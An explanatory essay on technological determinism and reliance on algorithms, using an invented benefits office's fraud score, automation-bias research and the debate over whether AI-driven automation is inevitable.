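# Technological determinism, reliance on algorithms, and what "AI wisdom" would ask of societies

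## What it means to leave a decision to an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into an output. Institutions use algorithms, mostly as software, to help settle questions that officials and professionals once settled alone. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), a paper on administrative law, lists bail, child protection, tenancy and credit among the decisions researchers have examined. Critics often worry that people hand decisions to these systems without deciding to. Some add that this was unavoidable because technology follows its own course and society adapts to it, a view known as technological determinism.

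An invented case shows how a decision can change hands without anyone handing it over.

### The benefits office

A town's benefits office handles several thousand claims a year. Its officers read each file, telephone the claimant when something looks odd, and pass a few claims to an investigator. They miss some fraud and put some honest people through weeks of questions. So the office buys a system that scores each new claim from 0 to 100 for fraud risk. The supplier has fitted the software to old claims, so a new claim scores high when it resembles ones that turned out to be fraudulent.

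For the first year, the score is one piece of evidence. An officer reads a claim from a woman who has changed address three times in twelve months, sees a score of 81, and rings her. She has been sleeping on relatives' sofas since her landlord sold the house. The officer notes this and pays the claim.

Then the caseload grows, and the score becomes the default. A manager asks officers to write a paragraph of explanation whenever they depart from it, while agreeing takes one click. Officers still overrule the score now and then, but each claim now reaches them with a presumed answer that takes extra work to reject.

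A couple of years later, the score determines the outcome. An officer with sixty claims to clear by the end of the day confirms the score on each one. The office's written policy is still that a trained member of staff decides every claim.

Eventually the officers who worked without the score retire or move on, and their replacements have learned the job using it. When a claimant's lawyer asks what the office would have looked for in the file without the score, nobody knows. The supplier doubles its price, and the office pays because it has no other way to assess a claim.

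At no point did anyone propose that software should decide who gets benefits.

Real offices often start where the invented one did. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). A month earlier, it told a member of Parliament in a written answer that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements may well be accurate. But the invented office could have kept making similar statements long after its officers stopped reading the files, because knowing who signed a decision tells us little about what settled it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an adviser to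 consult from authorising it to act. It also cites research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though those people kept final approval.

### Prediction, decision and judgement

The score of 81 is a prediction, which is an estimate of something nobody yet knows, based on known facts. A decision is a choice among actions, in this case whether to pay, refuse or investigate. The prediction alone is not enough to make that choice.

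Suppose that a fraction *p* of the claims with a given score are fraudulent, that investigating a fraudulent claim does an amount of good *F*, and that investigating an honest one does an amount of harm *H*. Then an investigation is worthwhile when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*F* + *H*). If the office gives the good and the harm equal weight, the cut-off is one half. If it thinks that investigating an honest family is four times as bad as catching a fraud is good, the cut-off rises to 0.8. The old claims can help the office estimate *p*, but they can't determine *F* or *H*, which depend on what the office ought to care about.

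Judgement means deciding what to do in a particular case by weighing reasons, including which aims matter, and answering for the result. The officer who rang the woman with three addresses exercised it. Whoever set the cut-off also did part of that work, perhaps an engineer at the supplier who left it at 70 because that produced a manageable number of alerts. That person weighed the aims once, for all claims, without meeting a claimant, and nobody in the office where everyone clicks "confirm" can answer for that choice.

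A fraud score is at least visibly separate from the action taken on it, but newer systems can remove that separation. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, observe that a calculator computes but does not decide what to compute, whereas an AI assistant can often produce a complete answer to the task. An officer could paste a whole file into one, ask whether to pay, and get a recommendation with reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use the language models behind chatbots, includes a scale for this kind of habit. A conversation rates as "moderate" when, typically three or more times, the user asks what to do and the AI recommends an action without helping the user think the choice through.

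### Delegating and ceding

Delegating a decision means choosing to hand it over on terms that let someone review the arrangement and take the decision back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams in which people work alongside AI agents, has stricter procedural requirements. Every delegation must be explicit and reversible, and the team must keep a register of what it has delegated and why. The framework's reason for requiring reversibility is that organisations under pressure to produce "ratchet delegation upward", which fits the benefits office rather well.

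To cede a decision is to let an automated output settle it without anyone assessing whether it should. This does not depend on how much the machine does. Suppose an office resolves at a public meeting to pay every claim that scores below 5 with no human check, has an officer audit a random sample each month, and plans to drop the rule if the audits go badly. That office has delegated a whole class of decisions without ceding them. The invented office ceded all of its decisions, even though a person signed every claim.

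Individuals can also leave decisions to an algorithm. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which someone strategically gives a discrete task to a tool, from "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, access to an AI assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. They interpret this pattern as characteristic of surrender. That interpretation may be slightly hasty, because people who had sensibly chosen to rely on a usually reliable source would show the same pattern.

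Amsterdam tried a system much like the invented one, and did so as a delegation. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* explains that the system, Smart Check, gave welfare applications a risk score based on data such as addresses, income, assets and earlier claims. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a pilot from April to July 2023 in which the algorithm labelled each application as worth investigating or not. One employee then checked the label, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Staff received training, and written instructions warned them against automation bias, the tendency to favour automated outputs and discount contrary information. The register now lists the system as out of use.

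These precautions did not settle whether the city should have built Smart Check. In an account of the project carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one participant, de Koning, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while a critic, de Zwart, saw a risk to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Benefit recipients may side with de Zwart. In the research that the Max Planck Society describes, even a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. An institution can be wrong to delegate a decision even if it does so openly, reviews the delegation and later withdraws it.

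To withdraw a delegation, an institution also needs to be able to work without the system. The invented office always had a contractual right to drop its system, but it lost the ability to do so. Shaw and Nave cite evidence of the same loss in medicine, where doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopy could become worse at diagnosis without it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) concludes that a hospital, court or public agency can adopt AI and preserve human capacity only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. It recommends keeping a record of where human judgement corrected the system and where dependence has become too deep to explain in ordinary terms. Without such maintenance, a decision that was properly delegated can gradually become a ceded one.

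### Right and wrong reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an automated output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors, which requires some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, stress that reliance is behaviour whereas trust is an attitude, and that a person can have one without the other. For example, an overworked officer may think a fraud score is unreliable and follow it anyway.

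Neither how often people agree with a machine nor how often they are right measures appropriate reliance. Suppose a score is right on 90 of 100 claims. An officer who confirms every score is right on 90 claims. A colleague who reads the files and rejects eight of the ten wrong scores, but also eight of the correct ones, is right on 90 as well. Despite their equal accuracy, the first officer over-relied on the score ten times and never under-relied, while the second over-relied twice and under-relied eight times.

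An officer who accepts a wrong score may have made the same mistake before seeing it, or may have had the right answer and changed it because of the score. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided first, then saw the advice, then decided again, so that researchers could tell these cases apart. A working benefits office rarely records an officer's opinion before the score appears, so it would struggle to tell which happened.

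Over-reliance produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments from the 1990s. People make errors of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. For example, an officer might stop an honest claim because it scored 85, even though payslips in the file explain everything. People make errors of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, as when an officer passes a forged tenancy agreement because the claim scored 12. The wrongly accused claimant will probably complain, but nobody will complain about the forgery, so an office that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will learn only about errors of commission.

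In Skitka's first experiment, students used a simple flight simulator, some with an automated monitoring aid. Those with the aid did better overall, but they missed events that it failed to announce and that the unaided students mostly caught. They also followed the aid's wrong prompts, even though they knew their gauges were always accurate.

Errors of omission can last a long time. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in Automation*).

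### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Blaming the crew, or the officer with sixty claims to clear, overlooks the people who arranged the work. In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, proposed terms that also cover these people. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms.

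False alarms are common when the event being detected is rare. Suppose 20 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and the scoring system flags 18 of them along with one in ten of the 980 honest claims. Of the 116 flags, 98 are false, and an officer who has investigated a few dozen may reasonably stop looking. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers who ignore the base rate of the event when they trade false alarms against missed cases. Disuse can have other causes too. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

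Abuse, the last of the four terms, is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how this affects human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. The benefits manager did this by requiring officers to write a paragraph for every disagreement but only click for every agreement. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If they are right, a course that teaches officers to be more sceptical doesn't address the cause of the problem, which is the manager's rule.

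One part of the scheme fits the benefits office badly. In the 1997 account, operators choose whether to switch the automation on, but the officers had no such choice because the score appeared on every file. The office was the one that could decide whether to use the score, and it never made that decision.

### Three questions

The causes of the office's drift look ordinary: a growing caseload, a lopsided rule about paperwork, and staff turnover. Someone could have changed each of them, but a determinist would say the drift was inevitable because any office under the same pressures would have ended up in the same place. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the AI industry. They expect competition to push AI companies into handing their own research to AI agents, starting with the work, then its review, and finally the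 decisions. Yet they also ask governments to monitor and respond to the process, which would be pointless if nothing could alter it.

If the scores are more accurate than the officers were, honest claimants may be better off in the office where everyone clicks "confirm", so the drift is less clearly wrong than the story makes it feel. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* reports research finding that such systems have replicated bias, invaded privacy and injured people's dignity, but also that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions.

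Possible ways to counteract reliance on algorithms include education, different working methods, professional norms, and rules about oversight and liability. More broadly, a society might cultivate collective prudence about whether, when and how to use AI, which some call "AI wisdom".

Someone who thinks the drift is inevitable has no practical reason to ask whether it is bad or how to remedy it, because neither answer could change what happens. The belief can also make itself true. A manager who holds it will not bother to negotiate an exit clause with the supplier or keep a few officers in practice at reading files, and after some years the office really will be unable to go back. The claim of inevitability therefore needs examining before the other two questions.

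## Technological determinism as a family of claims

Technological determinism, which implies that the benefits office was bound to drift, has "hard" versions that leave almost no room for human choice and "soft" ones that leave some. The name covers several claims that can be true or false independently, so evidence for one may not support another.

### From the hand-mill to the steamboat

In the best-known sentence on technological determinism, Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from this remark. The remark is shaky as history, because MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites research suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, since a central water-mill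 gave them more opportunity to extract dues.

In the early twentieth century the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that working with machinery leads people to stop explaining events by somebody's purposes. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that once the ingredients of an invention exist, somebody will put them together: "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Ogburn also thought that institutions adjust to major inventions only after a delay, which he called "cultural lag". According to Dotson's *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (2015), Jacques Ellul, a French writer of the 1950s, believed that technology seemed independent because societies had stopped judging it by any values except narrow ones such as efficiency and profit.

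Veblen's claim is about how machines affect people, and the steamboat question is about where machines come from. MacKenzie points out that a full determinist must hold both that technical change is the main cause of social change and that social factors do not cause technical change.

### Does technology have an inner logic?

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner makes a careful case that productive technology develops in a fixed order. He observes that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead.

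Heilbroner also explains why technologies should develop in a particular order. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and even Watt and Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Other industries must also be able to change their products to suit the new machine, and this requires specialised trades and a large stock of capital.

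These constraints show that some inventions can't come before others, but not that an invention must come once it is possible, which is the conclusion Ogburn and Thomas wanted. Heilbroner concedes that the system of interchangeable parts failed in France and England, for lack of government interest or market demand, before it succeeded in America. Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence than it looks. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) note in *Introductory essay* that apparent inventions of the same thing often turn out to be inventions of importantly different things.

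Social constructivists go further, holding that social groups, interests and interpretations determine which technologies succeed and what they become. In 1984, Pinch and Bijker's *The social construction of facts and artefacts* gave this approach two of its main terms. "Interpretative flexibility" means that different groups can see different things in the same object, and "closure" is the process by which the disagreement ends.

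Their example is the bicycle. Athletic young men in the 1870s saw the high-wheeled bicycle as fast and daring, while women were not supposed to ride it at all. When Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, few people liked it. Engineers found it awkward, many thought it ugly, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. But the tyre turned out to be fast, and in 1890 a rider on air tyres won every British championship for "safety" bicycles, the low-wheeled kind. The course notes *The Social Construction* explain that the tyre won acceptance as an answer to the need for speed rather than to vibration. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen says the process took nineteen years, by the end of which people took low wheels, rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

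So the bicycle did not develop in a straight line towards a predetermined design. But the air tyre was faster than the solid one, and would have won those races however people interpreted it. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, raise a different objection, that studies of this kind have paid too little attention to the structural influences that political economists and students of organisations examine.

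Edison's electric light shows how physics and social purposes fit together. A lamp of power *P* at voltage *V* draws a current *I* = *P*/*V*, and supply wires of resistance *R* waste power *I*²*R* as heat. A 100-watt lamp draws 10 amperes at 10 volts and one ampere at 100 volts, so the low-voltage lamp wastes 100 times as much power in the same wires. Reducing that waste to the same level would take wires with 100 times the cross-section, and copper was expensive. Edison therefore needed a high voltage and a low current, which meant a high-resistance lamp (100 ohms in this example, against one ohm for the low-voltage lamp).

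Walter Vincenti, an engineer turned historian, concluded that these laws left Edison largely without a choice. The lecture notes *Technological Determinism* quote an important condition, which is that this was true once Edison had decided to imitate gas lighting and compete with it commercially. MacKenzie and Wajcman treat the same story as a case of economic shaping, because the price of gas set the target. Both accounts can be right, since Edison took the goal from the market and physics then left few ways of reaching it. If technology has an inner logic, it seems to operate only after somebody has chosen a purpose.

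### Does technology fix social arrangements?

The historian Lynn White attributed feudalism to the stirrup. A rider with stirrups could strike hard without falling off, but mounted combat required costly horses, armour and training. White argued that society therefore reorganised to support a landed class of warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Even among the Franks, the explanation has to include the decline of trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and the opportunity to seize land for the knights.

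Heilbroner defends a narrower claim about work. A steam-powered factory needs workers in one place at fixed hours and managers to coordinate them, whereas craftsmen with hand tools could work at home when it suited them. The Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of older capitalist economies but a very different political system, so Heilbroner suggests that Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Even claims about work can be wrong, such as the one popular among engineers that the typewriter brought women into offices, since Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner settles for "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences the organisation of production but leaves much else undetermined.

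MacKenzie and Wajcman think that determinism is usually an oversimplified answer to a good question about society, and that its account of where technology comes from is simply mistaken. They also take seriously the political theorist Langdon Winner's suggestion that some technologies are more compatible with certain social relations than with others. Winner's example was nuclear power based on plutonium, which might require so much surveillance to prevent theft that civil liberties would suffer. They acknowledge that this had not happened by 1999, but an argument of this kind can be reasonable even if its prediction turns out to be wrong.

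### Sleepwalking

Winner also argued that people have choices about technology but "willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of their own lives. This claim, which Winner called technological somnambulism, is often mistaken for determinism but contradicts it.

One cause is the habit of thinking of technologies as tools that we pick up, use and put down, which draws attention away from the lasting changes they make to daily life. Another is that the people who make a technology are seldom the ones who live with it. More fundamentally, Winner argues that technologies rearrange ordinary activities so gradually that few people notice a decision being made. According to the teaching notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he rejects determinism as too sweeping and too passive, because it ignores the genuine choices that arise along the way.

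A society that sleepwalks into using technology looks the same from outside as one that has no choice, because both simply adapt. But the sleepwalking society could choose differently if its members stopped to ask whether they should adopt a technology, as the Amish do. Ethics Unwrapped's *technological somnambulism* describes an Amish community that installed a single shared telephone for emergencies. The Amish also took up solar power quickly because it suited their values. This is good evidence that a community can choose, but weaker evidence that a country can, because the Amish are protected by a state that has not given up modern weapons.

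Belief in determinism can itself stop people from questioning a technology. Dotson describes how the word "agribusiness" helped to present centralised industrial farming in the United States as the inevitable next stage, so that few people weighed its drawbacks. But people can also fail to question a technology simply because they are busy, as the staff at the benefits office were.

### A definition that almost nobody meets

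The political scientist Bruce Bimber tried to clear up the confusion by taking the words "technological" and "determinism" literally. As The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the 1994 collection, explains, Bimber found three accounts going under the one name:

- **Normative:** technology seems to run itself because people have come to judge it only by standards such as efficiency.
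- **Unintended consequences:** technology has social effects that nobody planned.
- **Nomological:** technological causes produce social effects in a law-like way.

Technological determinism, in the literal sense, means that events follow from laws and earlier conditions whatever people want, and that technology is what causes them. Only the nomological account fits this definition. The normative account fails because it treats people's attitudes as the cause, and attitudes can change. The account based on unintended consequences fails because an outcome that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

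It is hard to find anyone who holds the nomological account. Dotson denies that Ellul or Winner did, although Brey (1997), in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, reports that critics had accused both of holding a determinism that the evidence did not support. The review treats Heilbroner's essay as representative of the account, but Heilbroner allowed that policy and incentives steer invention. He thought determinism was a problem of one historical period, when technical change had accelerated and public control of it was still rudimentary.

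Marx is also a doubtful example of a technological determinist. MacKenzie observes that the "productive forces" in Marx's theory include human skill and knowledge as well as machines, and that *Capital* describes social relations shaping the technology of the factory. Ogburn and Thomas came close to strict determinism about invention, but that is only half of technological determinism.

Bimber concluded that any theory of history strict enough to count as technological determinism would be implausible, and recommended dropping the language of determinism. That solution is tidy, but it leaves no name for the weaker claims, some of which may be true.

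### Dafoe's continuum

In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Dafoe (2015) keeps the term but applies it more loosely, to claims that put relatively more emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. This makes constructivism and determinism the two ends of a continuum. Near the constructivist end, people choose their technologies and get roughly the effects they intended, while near the determinist end, neither the technologies nor their effects depend much on what any particular person chooses.

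Dafoe wrote partly because the field had turned "technological determinism" into an insult. Dafoe took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading journals on technology and society, 60 in all, and concluded that scholars use it mainly to dismiss other people's claims. The method probably exaggerates the hostility somewhat, because a search for the phrase is more likely to find people who attack determinism than people who make determinist arguments without calling them that.

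Dafoe also defines technology by its function. By this definition, military drill and double-entry bookkeeping can count as technologies alongside engines, because each is a way of getting something done. The definition also changes what a determinist has to show. American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 missile and, as MacKenzie and Wajcman report, ended up with significantly different designs. A determinist who defines technology by function can accept that difference and still point out that both rival states acquired long-range missiles.

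Unintended consequences, which Bimber's definition excluded, can lead to a harder form of determinism. People may freely choose a technology and then find that it has changed the options for their next choice. If this keeps happening, they have little control over where their choices lead, even though they make each one freely. The benefits office is a small example, since nobody chose the arrangement that resulted from the individual decisions made there.

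Finally, Dafoe argues that constructivists and determinists may each be right at a different scale. The historian Thomas Misa had similarly observed that determinist claims fail in close-up studies, but that those studies cannot show large trends. Misa recommended studying institutions that stand between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state. Dafoe adds a mechanism that connects the scales.

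### How free choices can add up to a fixed pattern

Dafoe calls the mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete in war and trade, and those that adopt what works tend to survive or be imitated. This competition confines technology and society together to a narrow range of paths.

This can happen without anyone losing the freedom to choose. In an invented example, many kingdoms each decide for themselves whether to drill their infantry. Some kings like parades, some distrust armed peasants, and one follows an astrologer's advice. A quarter of the kingdoms choose drill.

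Once in each generation, every kingdom fights another, chosen at random. A drilled army beats an undrilled one 80 per cent of the time, and the winner installs a cousin who runs the defeated kingdom in the winner's way. If *p* is the share of kingdoms with drill and *w* is the probability that a drilled army beats an undrilled one, the share grows in each generation by

(2*w* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*).

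With *w* at 0.8, the share rises from 25 per cent to 50 after two generations, 79 after four and 99 after eight. A historian who studied any one court would find personalities, quarrels and chance, and could truthfully report that the king might have decided otherwise, even though a comparison of the whole continent at the beginning and the end would show that drill had spread almost everywhere.

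This pattern depends on competitive pressure, however. If drill gives no advantage, *w* is one half and the share stays at a quarter. If *w* remains 0.8 but one in ten drilled kingdoms freely gives up drill after each round of wars, the share settles at about 81 per cent. If more than three in eight do, drill dies out. Free choice can therefore outweigh competition, but only if enough people keep choosing against the advantage.

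The selected outcome also doesn't have to be good for anyone. Military drill, for example, spreads because it wins battles, even though the peasants may have been happier without it.

Although MacKenzie and Wajcman are constructivists, they describe much the same pressure. They write that market competition forces technical change on firms, and that war and the threat of war also force it, because falling behind is expected to lead to defeat. Pistillo and colleagues make a claim of the same form when they predict that competition will push AI companies into handing over their research.

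They also raise the objection that selection takes time, so when technology changes quickly, a strategy that succeeds today may fail before competition has spread it. The theory is also circular if "what works" just means whatever survived, because then it can't be wrong. To test it fairly, researchers have to specify beforehand what the advantage is and how strong the competition is, and then look for variety where competition is weak. Japan comes close to such a test. Its rulers restricted gun making for more than two centuries while they faced little foreign threat, and the country rearmed with Western weapons within decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853.

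Dafoe presents adaptationism as one case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", which can also include constructivist accounts. Racing cyclists who preferred the faster tyre, for example, were also selecting a technology. Cyclists who kept solid tyres only lost some races, though, while a kingdom that refused to drill its soldiers might cease to exist.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes attributed a similar shift from freedom to constraint to the passage of time. His technological systems include companies, laws, skills and investments as well as equipment. The Frailest Thing's review summarises his theory of "technological momentum" as the view that constructivism best explains how young systems behave and determinism best explains mature ones. As a system grows, more people's jobs, habits and money depend on it, so it becomes harder to redirect. The benefits office,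 for example, could easily have dropped its fraud score in the first year, before much depended on it.

One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors. They learned to make ammonia by combining chemicals with hydrogen under high pressure, then used the technique to make wood alcohol and, later, petrol from coal. According to MacKenzie and Wajcman, Du Pont took up the ammonia and alcohol processes in America but did not see petrol as a natural next step. Germany, however, wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials in wartime. Farben built on its experience with high-pressure chemistry, but demand from the state helped determine what it made.

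Momentum can keep a poor system in place because so many people depend on it, while adaptationism implies that competition should remove it. Soviet industry shows both. Managers were rewarded for meeting short-term production targets, so they avoided new products, and reforms in 1965 slowed innovation further. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this contributed to the collapse of the Soviet system. If so, competition did select against the arrangement, but only after decades.

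### Snowmobiles, trenches and type

The Skolt Sámi of north-eastern Finland herded reindeer with skis and sledges until snowmobiles arrived in the 1960s. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto recorded what followed. Families bought the machines willingly, because they made travel much faster, and within about a decade most households had one. But herders chasing reindeer on noisy snowmobiles made the animals wilder, and they now needed cash for fuel and repairs. Many families gave up herding, and a fairly equal community became less equal.

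The Skolt case supports the claim that technology reshapes society through unintended consequences. It also shows competition within a village, since a herder who preferred skis still had to deal with reindeer frightened by other people's snowmobiles. It doesn't support the idea that technology follows an inner logic, because the Skolts had no part in developing the snowmobile. Nor does it show that snowmobiles have the same effects everywhere, since no way of life depends on them where people ride them for fun at weekends.

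Barbed wire began as a way to fence cattle on the American plains, and European armies used early machine guns largely in colonial wars. On the Western Front in the First World War, wire held attackers in the path of machine-gun fire, and together with heavy artillery the two helped produce a stalemate that lasted for years and that no general staff had planned for. The same weapons had produced quick, one-sided victories in the colonies, where usually only one side had them, so their effect depended on who was fighting whom. Military competition explains what the armies did next better than it explains the stalemate. Neither side could safely give up these weapons, and both worked hard to find a way past them, including new infantry tactics and, especially on the Allied side, tanks. The case fits both unintended consequences and adaptationism, and it counts against any rule that a given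 weapon produces a given kind of war.

Movable type is the hardest of these cases for a determinist. Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in China in the 1040s, about four centuries before Gutenberg's press in Mainz. In Europe, printing with type spread to hundreds of towns within fifty years and helped Luther's followers circulate their pamphlets faster than the Church could respond. Most Chinese printers kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks. Chinese printing needed thousands of characters, carvers' labor was cheap, and a publisher could store the blocks and print more copies when buyers appeared.

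If movable type were enough to transform a society, it should have transformed China first. A determinist can answer that type for an alphabet and type for thousands of characters are functionally different technologies, because the second does the same job much less efficiently. This is reasonable, but it makes the effect depend on a writing system, wages and the book trade, which is soft determinism at most. Chinese publishers turned to mechanised printing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, under pressure from foreign technology and commerce. Adaptationists can count that as convergence, but a theory that allows more than eight hundred years for it offers little guidance to people deciding what to do in the next ten.

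## The argument that AI's course is already fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) leave people very little to decide, unlike Heilbroner and Dafoe. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled roughly which technologies humanity will develop, and in roughly what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

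Their argument has six steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and often more than one person makes them.
2. Societies with no contact arrive at much the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Humanity cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
4. AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.
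5. The automation of virtually all jobs is therefore inevitable.
6. Full automation will do far more good than harm, so people should hasten it.

### Invented twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it two years later.

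Kevin Kelly gathers much more evidence of this kind in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*. In one survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. In a study of patent disputes, 45 per cent of cases involved two sides who could both prove they had working models within six months of each other. The patent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inventors are most likely to fight over priority when their dates are close.

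The psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many people had independently made each of 1,546 discoveries. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable and inventions inevitable, but the same distribution implies that some possible discoveries are never made. If a discovery has *m* discoverers on average, the chance that nobody makes it is *e*⁻ᵐ. With an average of one, 37 per cent of possible discoveries are never made, 37 per cent are made once, and 26 per cent are made more than once. A determinist can reply that many duplicates go unrecorded, so the true average is higher. With an average of three, only 5 per cent would go unmade. A determinist can also argue that later researchers will find whatever earlier ones missed.

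An invention may appear long after the technologies it builds on. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a painting from 1338, according to an Asterisk article by the creator of a timeline of more than 1,550 inventions. The timeline supports the idea that inventions depend on earlier ones, but its creator says nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

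Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that discoveries come in a certain order, but it doesn't show that a technology's ownership, pace of development or uses are fixed. The telephone became a private near-monopoly in the United States, while in Britain the Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912. Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930 but didn't run one until 1937, partly because the Air Ministry showed little interest. Kelly describes six teams of physicists who independently worked out a formula for nuclear chain reactions during the Second World War. Four treated it only as theory, and two used it in experiments, one of which went on to build a bomb.

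### Separate civilisations

When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues regard such convergence as normal and compare it to the evolution of similar camera-like eyes, which arose separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

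In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies with examples of technologies that societies ignored or lost. Mesoamericans made wheeled toys but not carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas used llamas to carry goods but never harnessed them to a vehicle. Roman builders had a durable concrete that nobody worked out how to reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

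A determinist can point out that wheels are common in Mexico City today. Drago objects that a theory can never be proved wrong if any eventual arrival counts as a success. That is a fair objection to claiming only that a technology will arrive eventually, but the wheels arrived through conquest, as Dafoe's account of military competition would predict.

The Aztec case also shows how much timing matters. By 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs did not, though disease and local allies probably helped Cortés at least as much. Even if two societies are on the same path, as Barnett and colleagues believe, the one further behind can still be conquered.

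### Power stations, bombs, codes and clones

People seem to have chosen to restrain nuclear power, at least in the United States, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this was easy because coal, oil and gas did the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite encryption, which the American government tried to control in the 1990s by classifying strong encryption as a munition and promoting a chip with a back door for officials. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

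They concede that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample. They say this is because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

Drago points out that Barnett and colleagues have narrowed their claim. They first said that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later defended this only for technologies that offer a decisive advantage. Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, much as Dafoe's theory would be if "what works" just meant whatever survived. This criticism goes a little too far, because anyone could have predicted that an atomic bomb would matter more in a war than a cloned baby.

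Nuclear weapons support the narrower claim only in part. Nine of the world's nearly two hundred states have them, although many more could have built them. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Many states without nuclear weapons could rely on an ally's, which a determinist may reasonably call a substitute. Countries did build the bomb, but that did not determine how many would have it or what they would do with it.

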